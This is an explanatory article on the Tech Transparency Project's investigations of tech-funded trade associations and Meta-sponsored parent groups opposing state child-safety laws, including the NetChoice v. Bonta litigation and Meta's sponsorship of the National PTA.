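# Tech Transparency Project investigations of tech-funded groups opposing AI and child-safety laws

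## What the Tech Transparency Project is and how it traces funding

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) is an American research group that investigates large technology companies, chiefly Google, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Amazon and Apple. It belongs to Campaign for Accountability (CfA), a nonprofit watchdog in Washington. Part of its work is trying to identify which trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups take funding from these companies while arguing for positions that suit them. In 2021 it opened a searchable database of recipients. Later reports covered organisations that resist or try to soften laws protecting children online, including the trade association NetChoice and parent groups that Meta pays. Some of the same organisations have since entered the dispute over state laws on artificial intelligence. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group with a similar name,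 is a separate body.

Campaign for Accountability (CfA) began work in May 2015. According to its *About Us* page, it has pursued members of Congress, payday lenders, rooftop solar companies and anti-abortion organisations, and it launched the Google Transparency Project in April 2016. That project studied Google's dealings with governments and its payments to outsiders. The project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017), for example, reported that Google had paid scholars millions of dollars for hundreds of papers supporting its policy interests. A critical essay on the technology blog Pixel Envy, *My 'Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group' T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions*, notes inaccuracies in the project's database of supposedly Google-funded researchers. In March 2020 CfA renamed the project the Tech Transparency Project and extended it to the other large platforms.

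Katie Paul, a specialist in tracking criminal activity on online platforms, directs the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), and CfA's executive director, Michelle Kuppersmith, oversees it. TTP's *About Us* page lists its funders as the Omidyar Network, the Bohemian Foundation, the Kapor Center, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Skoll Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and David Magerman, formerly of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. TTP is openly critical of technology companies. On the same page, it accuses them of building "influence machines" that have impeded antitrust agencies, and it belongs to a coalition called Freedom from Facebook and Google.

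### Why companies work through outside groups

A company that lobbies against a bill in its own name is an obvious interested party, so its argument is more persuasive when a chamber of commerce, a free-market institute and a small-business group also make it. During the 2021 antitrust debates in Congress, ProMarket reported that think tanks and other groups funded by Google, Facebook and Amazon tended to weigh in, sometimes without disclosing the funding. Such groups also increase the number of people lobbying against a bill. *The United States*, an account of the technology lobby by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, includes a witness's description of the last days of California's 2025 legislative session. She guessed that a hundred people were lobbying in the Capitol rotunda, and by her count half of them had come to defeat a single bill, the Automated Decisions Safety Act. Some were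 company lobbyists, and the rest came from trade associations and other industry-funded groups.

These outside bodies take several legal forms. A trade association represents the shared interests of companies that pay to be members. The IRS classes it as a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code. It may lobby on matters related to its purpose, and it may have to tell members that their dues pay for lobbying. A think tank publishes research and policy proposals, usually as a charity under section 501(c)(3) or as part of a university. An advocacy group campaigns for a cause, either as a charity or as a "social welfare organization" under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby more than a charity can.

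None of these groups has to tell the public which companies fund it. Most file a Form 990, the annual tax return for US nonprofits, which has a schedule covering large contributors. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that nonprofits other than private foundations generally don't have to disclose contributors' names to the public. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) summarises regulations under which charities must still report the names to the IRS, but trade associations and social welfare organisations report only the amounts. Companies have no legal duty to disclose these gifts, as the Center for Public Integrity found when it built a database of corporate contributions.

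Public disclosure therefore depends largely on habit. Trade associations commonly publish their member lists because having well-known members is an asset. Think tanks vary widely in how much they reveal about donors, according to the Think Tank Funding Tracker's *About* page. An advocacy group with one large backer can choose not to name it.

"Tech-funded group" is the neutral term for any outside organisation that receives money from a technology company. Critics use "front group" for an organisation that they say presents itself as independent while serving a funder it hides or barely discloses. Journalists use "astroturfing" for the related practice of paying for campaigns that only look independent, one of the tactics listed in Nieman Reports' *Journalists From Across the Globe Join Forces to Investigate Big Tech Lobby*. Proof of payment is enough to call a group tech-funded, but calling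 it a front also requires evidence about who decides what it says.

### What each kind of evidence proves

TTP's firmest evidence is a grant listed with its amount on a Form 990. Nonprofits must use this form to report the grants they make to other organisations, so the giver's return shows the recipient, the amount and the year. Companies do not file the form, so a company's gift to a nonprofit leaves no such entry.

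TTP's study of the American Edge Project, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigned against antitrust bills, shows both the value and the limits of tax returns for tracing funding. *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* used the group's 2020 return to show that it had paid eight of its coalition members between $7,500 and $25,000 each. The largest grant went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which in October 2020 published a 21-page paper on technology and national security that acknowledged American Edge's funding on its last page.

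TTP had to infer where American Edge's own money came from. The group's tax return recorded a single donation of $4 million between December 2019 and October 2020 but did not name the donor. In May 2020, a Facebook spokesperson had told the *Washington Post* that the company was "contributing to" the group. TTP concluded from these two facts that Facebook was the sole funder, and Campaign for Accountability's press release, *TTP Investigation* (2022), repeated that conclusion. The reasoning is sound for that period, provided Facebook's contribution arrived within it, but it does not apply to later years. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* puts Meta's gifts at $38 million over the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, citing tax records and CNBC reporting. The source of a further $47.5 million in the 2021–22 fiscal year remains unknown.

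A company's own list of recipients ranks next as evidence of funding. Because the list comes from the payer, the connection is hard for a listed group to deny. But such lists often omit the amount and purpose of the gift, and they can be out of date. The Future of Music Coalition told TTP that Google kept listing it after funding stopped in 2016.

In early 2025, Google removed 214 groups from its published list of groups it supports and added 101. In *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025), the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) counted 58 organisations concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion among the removals. TTP began by saying that Google had "sharply reduced its support" for such groups, but acknowledged a few lines later that Google might have stopped paying them or might only have stopped naming them. The evidence doesn't show which, so it doesn't support the opening claim.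 Google confirmed to CNBC that it had given one of the removed groups, the National Network to End Domestic Violence, $75,000 in 2024, but did not explain the removal. It said that the groups it supports "change from year to year" according to where its contributions have most effect. The list covers only the "most substantial contributions", so a group's absence doesn't prove that Google gave it nothing.

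Comparing a company's list of recipients with a tax return can reveal more than either document alone. Facebook listed the National Black Chamber of Commerce as a recipient from 2015 to 2019 but not in 2020, when American Edge gave the chamber $10,000. TTP did not show that one payment replaced the other, but someone who read only Facebook's list would have concluded that the relationship had ended.

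Membership and sponsor pages are weaker evidence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to TechNet, a trade association whose members normally pay dues, but the membership page does not show how much a company pays or whether it asked for a given position. In 2022, TTP found that Apple belonged to several groups opposing right-to-repair laws, although the company had recently publicly supported wider access to parts and repair instructions. The membership list does not show whether Apple was content to let others fight the laws or disagreed with its own associations.

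Coalition membership is even weaker evidence of funding, because members may pay nothing and receive nothing. TTP could document payments to 12 of American Edge's 24 member organisations. Eight received grants from American Edge, and Facebook paid the other four directly. TTP described all 12 as receiving money from Facebook, which treats American Edge's grants as Facebook's own.

Links inferred from staff histories are the weakest evidence of funding. The Tech Transparency Project's *Our Tools* includes charts of people who moved between Google and the US government or European governments. Such a career shows that a person knows people on both sides and may share their outlook, but it isn't evidence of payment, and former employees can oppose a company as easily as help it. Staff histories are most useful as leads, or as a supplement when other records already establish the funding.

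### The Tech Funding Database

TTP built its funding database from voluntary disclosures by Google, Facebook and Amazon. Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021), published on 10 August, introduced it as a search tool for US organisations that any of the three companies had disclosed funding between 2015 and 2021, though Amazon had not yet released its 2021 list. The American Principles Project, a conservative group, had opened a similar tracker three weeks earlier, which it announced in *APP Launches Online Tool to Track Big Tech's Political Influence* (2021).

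TTP counted at least 771 recipients, including policy institutes, partisan organisations, university programmes, health and addiction charities, child-protection groups and downtown business associations. The total therefore shows how widely the companies give, but is a poor guide to how many organisations speak for them on legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies ramp up spending on political influence groups* notes that the data also lacked the exact amount of each contribution, so a token sponsorship counted the same as a large annual gift.

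All three companies had funded 58 of the groups, though not necessarily in the same year. TTP described this subset as heavy on politics and policy. It included the Republican and Democratic Governors Associations, the Progressive Policy Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and Americans for Tax Reform. It also included the American Antitrust Institute, which argues for vigorous enforcement against dominant companies, so accepting a company's money does not necessarily mean that a group agrees with it.

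Showing that a funder controls a group would require a different kind of evidence. TTP mentioned one possible example, the New America Foundation, which pushed out a prominent critic of Google after reportedly receiving a complaint from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor. That account comes from reporting on a particular episode, which the database could not have revealed. TTP offered nothing comparable for most of the 771 groups.

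TTP also inferred the companies' motives from the timing of their gifts. Google and Facebook disclosed similar numbers of recipients until 2017. In 2018 Google's count rose to nearly double Facebook's, and in 2020 Amazon overtook Google. TTP tied Google's rise to California's consumer privacy law and new federal legislation against sex trafficking, and Amazon's to antitrust pressure and its pursuit of government cloud contracts. These explanations are plausible, but ordinary growth in corporate giving or fuller disclosure could also explain the increases. In the launch announcement, Campaign for Accountability's *New Searchable Database Shows Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021), Kuppersmith asked only that people view these groups' statements in support of the companies "with proper context".

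The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) added Apple-funded groups to its database on 31 May 2022, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Tech Funding Database Adds Apple-Funded Groups Stalling on Climate Action* (2022). An August 2025 update brought the disclosures from 2021 up to the latest available, and a post that month listed the companies covered as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple (Tech Transparency Project, 2025). In 2021 TTP had planned to add information from Form 990s and press reports, but in 2025 it still described the database as based on company disclosures. The database also does not cover Microsoft or OpenAI, so a search that finds nothing reveals little about who funds a group active on AI legislation.

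### The argument over TTP's own money

Since TTP's first week, critics have asked who funds it, the same question it asks about other groups. Roberts (2016), in *Who's Behind This Shadow Group Attacking Google?*, reported in *Fortune* that the new Google Transparency Project would not name its backers, and suspected an astroturf campaign. Microsoft denied being a donor, and Oracle, then fighting Google in court over intellectual property, did not answer. Four months later, Oracle senior vice president Ken Glueck confirmed that the company was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)" (Roberts, 2016, *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*). CfA's deputy director declined to name the others or explain the secrecy. Glueck's on-the-record statement establishes that Oracle gave money, but the amount and dates are still unknown.

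That summer, a Silicon Valley news blog suggested that money from the Gates and Hewlett foundations might have reached CfA through the New Venture Fund, a large sponsor of nonprofit projects. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Correction* (2016) reported that CfA was instead a project of the Hopewell Fund, and that officials of both organisations said neither foundation had given to Hopewell.

TTP now states, in the present tense, that it "does not accept any donations from corporations", without mentioning the Oracle money. Foundation grants, unlike corporate gifts, appear on the givers' tax returns. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a compilation of those filings, lists $4.4 million in grants to CfA from 19 funders between 2020 and 2024. Grants whose stated purpose names TTP account for about $1.3 million of that, all from the Omidyar, Kapor and Open Society philanthropies,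 which TTP acknowledges. TTP's page does not list some other large donors to CfA, including the New Venture Fund ($1 million) and Reset Tech ($300,000), although some of their money may have paid for CfA's other work. InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run site that profiles advocacy groups, calls TTP left-leaning and cites several of the acknowledged donors as evidence.

Pixel Envy made the most careful attempt to trace the rest. CfA had reported in a state filing that five donors, each giving at least a tenth of its revenue, supplied about 75% of its funding in 2020. The blog could identify three of them, and CfA did not reply to its questions. Pixel Envy found no evidence of impropriety and doubted that TTP was a front for anyone, but it did find a double standard. CfA had criticised Engine, a lobbying group for start-ups, for quietly advancing Google's interests, including by filing a brief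 supporting Google in its case against Oracle. In that criticism, CfA had not mentioned that Oracle had reportedly funded the Google Transparency Project.

He also noted that TTP had published nothing on Oracle's lobbying or on Microsoft, although both companies are large and influential. He allowed that limited staff could explain the choice. A donor's interest could distort the work through the selection of targets, even if every figure were correct. Glueck defended the project's output as "100 percent public records and accurate", and anyone can check a grant on a Form 990, regardless of who paid for the research. Roberts objected that a group with hidden backers has an incentive to misrepresent even true data.

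## 2023: trade associations against state child-safety bills

On 3 May 2023 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) published *Big Tech's Scramble to Stop Child Safety Laws*, a report on trade associations fighting state bills to protect children online. TTP noted that Google, Amazon and TikTok were publicly promising to keep young users safe while associations they belonged to lobbied against the bills and sued to stop a law that California had already passed. Michelle Kuppersmith, executive director of TTP's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, said in its press release, *TTP Report* (2023), that the companies were using "front groups" because compliance would cut into profits and open opposition could damage a company's reputation.

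TTP also found that the companies did a fair amount of lobbying in their own names. Google and Meta registered to lobby on a New Jersey bill, Amazon and TikTok hired firms to lobby on one in New York, and a Meta representative testified against one in Texas. Fear of publicity therefore can't be the companies' only reason for working through trade associations.

### Two models for a state law

Most of the bills followed either California's or Utah's approach. California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, drawing on a British code that came into force in 2020. The act covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including services not aimed at them. According to TTP, companies would have to give minors the highest privacy settings by default, consider how a product's design could endanger them, and alert them when their location is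 being monitored. The act also bans "dark patterns", interface designs that trick minors into giving up personal information.

Judge Milan D. Smith (2026) describes two other duties that became central in court in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. A company must either estimate the ages of its young users or give all users the protections meant for children. It must also write a "data protection impact assessment", a report on the risks its data handling poses to children and how it will reduce them. Penalties run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

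Utah gave more of the decisions to parents. A law Governor Spencer Cox signed in 2023 requires social media companies to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 opens an account, and give parents access to the account. Companies must also lock minors out between 10:30pm and 6:30am unless a parent allows access. A companion law bans design features that addict minors and lets users sue for the harm.

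TTP counted at least nine other states with bills that copied or borrowed from California's. It found Utah-style proposals in Arkansas, where the governor had signed one, and in Ohio, Texas, Louisiana and Wisconsin, among others. The strength of the associations' objections depends on which law a bill follows, because Utah's requires companies to check ages and California's does not.

### The associations and their backers

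At least a dozen technology trade groups work in state capitals, many with overlapping memberships, according to Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*. NetChoice is libertarian and frequently sues states. Chamber of Progress, which the former Google executive Adam Kovacevich founded in 2020, appeals to Democrats, for example by arguing that a social media rule could hurt marginalised communities. TechNet dates from 1997, represents nearly 90 companies and lobbies in all 50 states. Matthew Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told Pluribus that with so many bills to cover, the groups were playing "a bit of zone defense".

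The table sets out the seven organisations in TTP's report and what TTP recorded each of them doing.

| Organisation | Backers named by TTP | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok, among other members | Sued California; testified in Maryland; asked Utah's governor for a veto |
| CCIA | Large technology companies, as members | Opposed bills in Connecticut, Minnesota and New Mexico; filed a brief in the California case |
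| Chamber of Progress | The major technology companies | Opposed bills in Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota; filed a brief in the California case |
| TechNet | None named in the report; its public member list includes Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Opposed bills in Connecticut and Maryland; lobbied in New York |
| State Privacy and Security Coalition | "Tech-funded", no companies named | Testified in Maryland |
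| Tech:NYC | "Funded by Big Tech", no companies named | Lobbied in New York |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Amazon, Google and Facebook, as past funders | Filed a brief in the California case |

The link between the largest platforms and NetChoice is well documented, since NetChoice publishes its member list and judges have cited the list. There is less evidence linking the platforms to the State Privacy and Security Coalition and Tech:NYC. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, so gifts from three technology companies are weak evidence of why it sided with NetChoice.

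### The California suit as a reason to wait

NetChoice sued California in December 2022, arguing that the design code violates the First Amendment. TTP found that over the next few months the associations repeatedly cited this suit to legislators elsewhere as a reason not to act. In February 2023, Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress urged a Connecticut committee to "steer away" from a law facing a constitutional challenge. CCIA wrote to lawmakers in Minnesota and New Mexico about "constitutional concerns"; its New Mexico letter arrived the day before a committee voted 8–0 in the bill's favor. In March, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, asked Governor Cox to veto Utah's bills and said the legislature should at least wait for the California case to end.

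TTP read Szabo's letter as an implicit threat that NetChoice or another group would sue Utah too. Later events support that reading, since by November 2025 NetChoice had brought at least 22 suits in 14 states, including Utah, Arkansas, Ohio and Maryland, according to Maryland's federal district court in *NetChoice v. Brown*. The associations could fairly reply that they had accurately warned of a legal risk. But NetChoice was creating some of the uncertainty that it and its allies cited, and the advice to wait had no clear end date. In March 2026, more than three years after NetChoice sued, an appeals court sent the California case back to a lower court.

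Maryland legislative records show another organisation using NetChoice's court papers as lobbying material, an example that TTP did not mention. For a March 2023 hearing on the state's design code bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2023) lists the Maryland Chamber of Commerce as offering information, not as an opponent. But the chamber's filings included NetChoice's motion to block the California law and five of the sworn declarations supporting the motion.

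### The Maryland hearing of 8 March 2023

Szabo testified in person at that hearing, before the state Senate Finance Committee. According to TTP, he introduced himself as a "lifelong Maryland resident" and a "parent" whose wife is a child therapist. He said the bill made him "nervous" because it would harm his family, his neighbours and his children's ability to be online. He did not mention that he was NetChoice's vice president and general counsel.

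Senator Benjamin Kramer, who sat on the committee and sponsored the bill, challenged Szabo for not saying that he represented the large technology companies. "I don't work for Big Tech," Szabo replied. He called NetChoice a "small business" with 11 employees and said its revenue was "not that big". TTP countered that NetChoice took in more than $14 million in 2021, citing ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns.

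The committee's files recorded Szabo's affiliation with NetChoice, which complicates the charge that he concealed it. The witness list gives NetChoice as his organisation. In his written statement, *Maryland SB 844 Opposition Testimony* (Szabo, 2023), dated the day before the hearing, he gave his title at the top and told the senators that NetChoice was suing California over a nearly identical law. Campaign for Accountability's press release stated that he "only identified himself" as a resident and parent, which accurately describes his spoken introduction but omits his written statement.

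His answer to Kramer is harder to defend. NetChoice may well have had 11 employees, and $14 million is modest for a company, but Kramer was asking about the interests behind the testimony. Two weeks earlier, another NetChoice official had described the association quite differently to a Maryland House committee. In *Opposition Testimony*, Lilly (2023) gave his job title in the opening lines and said that NetChoice was made up of "America's leading tech businesses".

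TTP saw Szabo's remark as part of a wider pattern of large companies presenting small ones as the victims of regulation. CCIA's letters to several states warned that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups. TTP treated this argument as a cover for large companies' interests and did not examine whether the costs were real. The version of the bill that Maryland eventually passed exempts many small firms. It applies to businesses that have more than $25 million in annual revenue, handle the personal data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or earn half their revenue from selling such data. A local shop would usually be exempt, but a website with a small staff and a large audience might not be.

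### Weaker links: Goldman, Masnick and a newspaper

TTP also reported that Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting NetChoice in court. NetChoice's website displayed declarations from employees of IMDb and Goodreads that did not mention that Amazon, a NetChoice member, owns both services. TTP usefully caught this omission, but it did not mention another declaration in the Maryland case file, from the independent blogging service Dreamwidth.

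The report is less convincing on two individuals. One is Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who supported NetChoice's case. TTP pointed out that he is on the faculty of the university's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, which received Google money under a *cy pres* settlement, where some of the money from a class action goes to charities or research bodies instead of the people who were harmed. TTP did not report that Goldman received any of it, and a payment to settle a lawsuit is weak evidence that the company was buying support. His objections also go well beyond what a favour to a funder would require. Goldman's *Challenge to Maryland’s “Kid Code” Survives Motion to Dismiss* calls California's code a "segregate-and-suppress law" and its imitators a "censorship bandwagon".

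Mike Masnick edits the blog Techdirt and founded the Copia Institute, a think tank that lists Google as a corporate supporter. This is a closer link than Goldman's, because the money goes to an organisation he founded, but TTP gave no amount and no evidence that it shaped his view. He has consistently opposed such laws, and the institute filed its own brief against the California code, described in Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Ninth Circuit That The District Court Got* (2024). In his June 2026 post *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, he also criticised most of the internet industry for staying out of a Supreme Court case on age checks for pornography sites.

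TTP drew a similar connection in Minnesota, where the *Star Tribune* newspaper opposed the design code bill. The newspaper's chief executive, Steve Grove, once ran Google News Lab. But the newspaper had its own obvious motive, since it had argued that the bill could bankrupt it.

### Who decides what the associations say

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress both told Pluribus News that their member companies do not vote on the groups' positions. Meta says on its website that "we do not always agree with every policy or position" of the outside groups it belongs to. If both statements are accurate, a member list cannot show that Meta or Google approved a particular letter or lawsuit.

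Katie Paul, TTP's director, said in the same article that the groups' political branding may appeal to Republicans or Democrats, but "ultimately they are rowing in the same direction", against any form of technology regulation. David Edmonson of TechNet said it helps the industry when groups are "kind of rowing in the same direction", though he added that each has its own priorities.

Paul's description fits the child-safety bills well, but "any form" of regulation is too broad. After California passed a general privacy law in 2018, industry lobbyists helped write an alternative, and more than a dozen states adopted versions of it. The companies can evidently accept rules they help write. Members may still influence an association without a vote, because they pay the dues and can leave if they dislike how it spends them. TTP published no instructions from a company to NetChoice, so its evidence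 supports a claim of shared interests but not of direct control.

### *NetChoice v. Bonta* and the merits of the objections

The associations objected to the bills on free speech and privacy grounds. In his written testimony, Szabo argued that making a company assess potentially harmful material before publishing it amounts to censorship in advance. He also called the bill too vague to follow because it covered services that a "significant number" of minors use "routinely", without defining either term. CCIA and others argued that age checks would force websites to collect sensitive data from everyone.

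In September 2023, a federal district court granted NetChoice a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the whole California law while the case continued. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit appeals court kept the block on the impact assessments, finding that they probably violate the First Amendment, but lifted most of the rest. Some groups without technology companies as members share this First Amendment objection. The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the decision in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, published by ACLU of Northern California, while noting that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

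The appeals court lifted the rest of the block because NetChoice had brought a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its effect on a particular company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that such a challenger must identify the full range of situations a law covers, then show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. The district court blocked the whole law a second time in March 2025. On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit again narrowed the block.

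NetChoice had argued that a law covering services "likely to be accessed by children" regulates content every time it applies. Smith, writing for the panel, disagreed because a company can fall under the law if its audience data shows many young users, regardless of what it publishes. The state suggested that ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps might qualify. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and had not shown how the law would affect other companies.

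The evidence for the privacy objection was also weak. The district court had assumed that estimating ages would require collecting private information. Smith pointed out that California had offered evidence of methods that need no extra data, and that a company could skip the estimate by protecting all users equally. He sent the question back for more fact-finding. CCIA's *Online Safety 2025 State Landscape* (2025) counters that estimates are unreliable, so companies may feel they have to verify ages anyway. The privacy concern is stronger for Utah-style laws, which explicitly require verification.

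NetChoice had more success arguing vagueness, though the court faulted different phrases from those Szabo had attacked in Maryland. The panel left the block in place for four limits on using children's data and for the ban on dark patterns. Those provisions depend on what is "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being or in the "best interests of children". California offered examples, such as using a child's information to connect them with an abuser. Smith called these extreme cases and said the harder questions were about lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

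Both sides claimed victory and overstated the decision, which addressed only what NetChoice was likely to prove and did not settle whether the law was constitutional. NetChoice announced that the court had found most of the law unconstitutional, noting that five of the six provisions it challenged remained blocked. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) said the court had upheld the law's constitutionality. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the law might go unenforced for some time, because the state had agreed to delay enforcement when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge.

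The rulings so far support the associations' objections to particular provisions, but not their claim that a design code is unconstitutional as a whole. A legislature can also fix some of the faults. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in court, argues that the state could delete the vague phrases and keep the limits on data and manipulation.

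### The laws since 2023

District courts blocked several Utah-style laws, but in 2026 appeals courts increasingly sided with the states. In June the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to restore Ohio's parental-consent law for under-16s (Smyth, 2026, *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored*). In October Georgia won the right to enforce its age checks (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*), and Florida won a similar ruling (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). NetChoice still wins some cases, and in February 2026 a judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors (Syracuse Law Review, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). Free-speech arguments that persuaded many trial judges now look less certain to succeed on appeal.

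Maryland's design code bill passed the House in 2023 but went no further that session. A revised version became law in 2024. The state's attorney general had advised that it was "not clearly unconstitutional" but carried "some risk", according to The Daily Record's *Big Tech lawsuit over MD ‘Kids Code’ can move forward, judge rules* (2025). NetChoice sued in February 2025. That November a federal judge let the case proceed and left the law in force, and in July 2026 he allowed NetChoice to add a claim that the law burdens interstate commerce, as MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reported. He has not ruled on whether the code is constitutional. Maryland kept two features that failed in California, the impact assessments and the phrase "best interests of children", but defined the phrase by listing specific harms.

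Nebraska and Vermont passed design codes in 2025, and South Carolina followed in February 2026. EPIC says all three avoid the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague, which would make the California ruling harder to use against them. South Carolina's law requires "reasonable care" to prevent harms such as "compulsive usage", and it took effect on signing. NetChoice sued four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026).

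Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a design code in 2024 but signed one in 2025. In *Civil Rights Orgs Blast Big Tech's "Get-of-Jail-Free" Card*, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that backed the bill, calls the 2025 law the first such code to let families sue. NetChoice challenged the law in November 2026 (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). It argues that the required "age assurance" would push websites to collect sensitive data from all users, and that limits on using minors' data could stop them from finding and removing underage accounts. NetChoice cited court orders against similar laws in California, Texas, Arkansas, Utah and Louisiana, but did not mention that year's defeats in Ohio and Georgia. Vermont's law is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

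## 2025 and 2026: Meta's paid parent groups and influencers

In 2025 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) turned from trade associations to parent groups, doctors and family influencers. People don't expect a parent-teacher association to speak for an industry, as they know a trade association does. TTP published three reports on Meta's payments to such allies, in August 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. Much of the material concerns Teen Accounts, the protections Meta introduced for Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in September 2024. Teen Accounts have stricter default privacy settings, content restrictions and time-limit reminders, and parents get supervision tools.

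TTP interprets all these payments as an attempt to hold off regulation, but they funded different activities. An influencer paid to praise Teen Accounts is advertising a product. A charity that accepts Meta's sponsorship and later praises Teen Accounts is publicly endorsing the product, perhaps sincerely. The three reports contain much less evidence of lobbying, which is an attempt to get a particular bill passed or defeated.

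### The National PTA and other funded groups

*Inside Meta's Spin Machine on Kids and Social Media*, which the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) published on 26 August 2025, dealt mainly with endorsements. TTP compared Meta's product announcements and submissions to regulators with archived sponsor pages and the groups' disclosures. It also asked the groups how much Meta paid them.

The main example was the National PTA, the national body for American parent-teacher associations, which has more than 20,000 chapters and nearly 4 million members, according to CNBC (2025). Meta's announcement of Teen Accounts quoted the association's president, Yvonne Johnson, saying that it "applauds Meta" for launching them, but did not mention that Meta sponsored the PTA. Meta and the PTA also collaborated on a parent's guide to Instagram and on events promoting the new accounts. TTP traced the relationship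 to 2010, when Facebook promised the PTA in-kind support worth $1 million.

Neither Meta nor the PTA would say how much Meta had given in total, but one figure emerged in November 2025 in a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. Politico reported that, according to the filing, Meta paid the PTA $110,000 in 2018 as part of a partnership to host 200 community safety events; the article is reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta and TikTok Are Co-Opting Parents to Cover-Up Lies* (2025). *The Fox is in the Hen House* (2026), by firstfish and Champney, two critics of technology in schools, quotes litigation documents describing the PTA as a potential "public validator" for Meta, but dates the $110,000 partnership to 2014. The districts selected their excerpts to support their case, and the underlying evidence was still sealed when Politico reported on it.

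The PTA told CNBC that it took the sponsorship to have a "seat at the table" and does not endorse any platform, but Johnson's praise for Teen Accounts comes close to an endorsement. The PTA did disagree with its sponsors on at least one measure. In March 2025 ParentsSOS, a coalition of bereaved families, complained that the association was working with companies that had lobbied against an online-safety measure the PTA supported.

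Like Meta, TikTok paid the PTA. The school districts' filing quotes TikTok officials writing that the association's chief executive would "do press statements for us" after TikTok became a sponsor. In 2024 TikTok also funded more than $300,000 in grants to local and regional PTAs.

Meta has supported ConnectSafely, an online-safety nonprofit in Silicon Valley, since at least 2017. The group has written parents' guides to several Meta products, including its AI chatbot. In 2023 Meta's safety chief, Antigone Davis, cited the group's Instagram guide in a court declaration supporting NetChoice's suit against Utah's social media law. Davis did not mention that Meta funded ConnectSafely. TTP did not report that ConnectSafely itself had taken a position on the case.

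Meta funds PROJECT ROCKIT, an Australian anti-bullying group whose chief executive, Lucy Thomas, also praised Teen Accounts in Meta's announcement. After Australia passed its ban on social media for under-16s in November 2024, Thomas said in a television interview that the ban might make online life "unsafe for young people". She did not mention Meta's funding in the interview. Thomas told TTP that many academics shared her position and that her group's partnerships include a "mandatory independence clause".

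Both groups have also criticised Meta, their funder. In January 2025 they joined other members of its Safety Advisory Council in raising concerns about the company's decision to end third-party fact-checking.

Meta spokeswoman Liza Crenshaw replied that all the groups "clearly disclose on their websites" that Meta supports them, and that Meta lists the partnerships on its help pages. Meta therefore did not keep the funding secret, but the Teen Accounts announcement did not mention that Meta paid the groups Johnson and Thomas led.

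### Meta's lab and its research grants

The August 2025 report also covered Trust, Transparency & Control Labs (TTC Labs), which Meta launched in 2017. TTC Labs publishes reports on the workshops and consultations behind Meta's products for young people. Its website carries Meta's logo, and one of its leaders is a Meta executive.

TTP found official documents in which Facebook wrote about TTC Labs as though it were a separate body. In 2021 Facebook told Australia's online-safety regulator that it had "co-developed" a design guide with TTC Labs, without explaining that it had created the lab. The same year it described the lab to Ireland's data protection regulator as an "external collaboration". These descriptions are some of the report's strongest evidence because they are Facebook's own, although TTP did not show that either regulator was misled. Meta responded that its logo appears prominently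 on the lab's website and reports, but that does not explain the wording.

TTP was less persuasive about academic research. It identified three rounds of Instagram grants announced between 2018 and 2021, with awards of up to $50,000 in the last round. It argued that the resulting work helped Meta claim that research on social media's harms was inconclusive. But many of the projects had little to do with those harms. One studied how isolation in space affects astronauts' social media use, and another looked at safety information for people taking selfies near cliffs.

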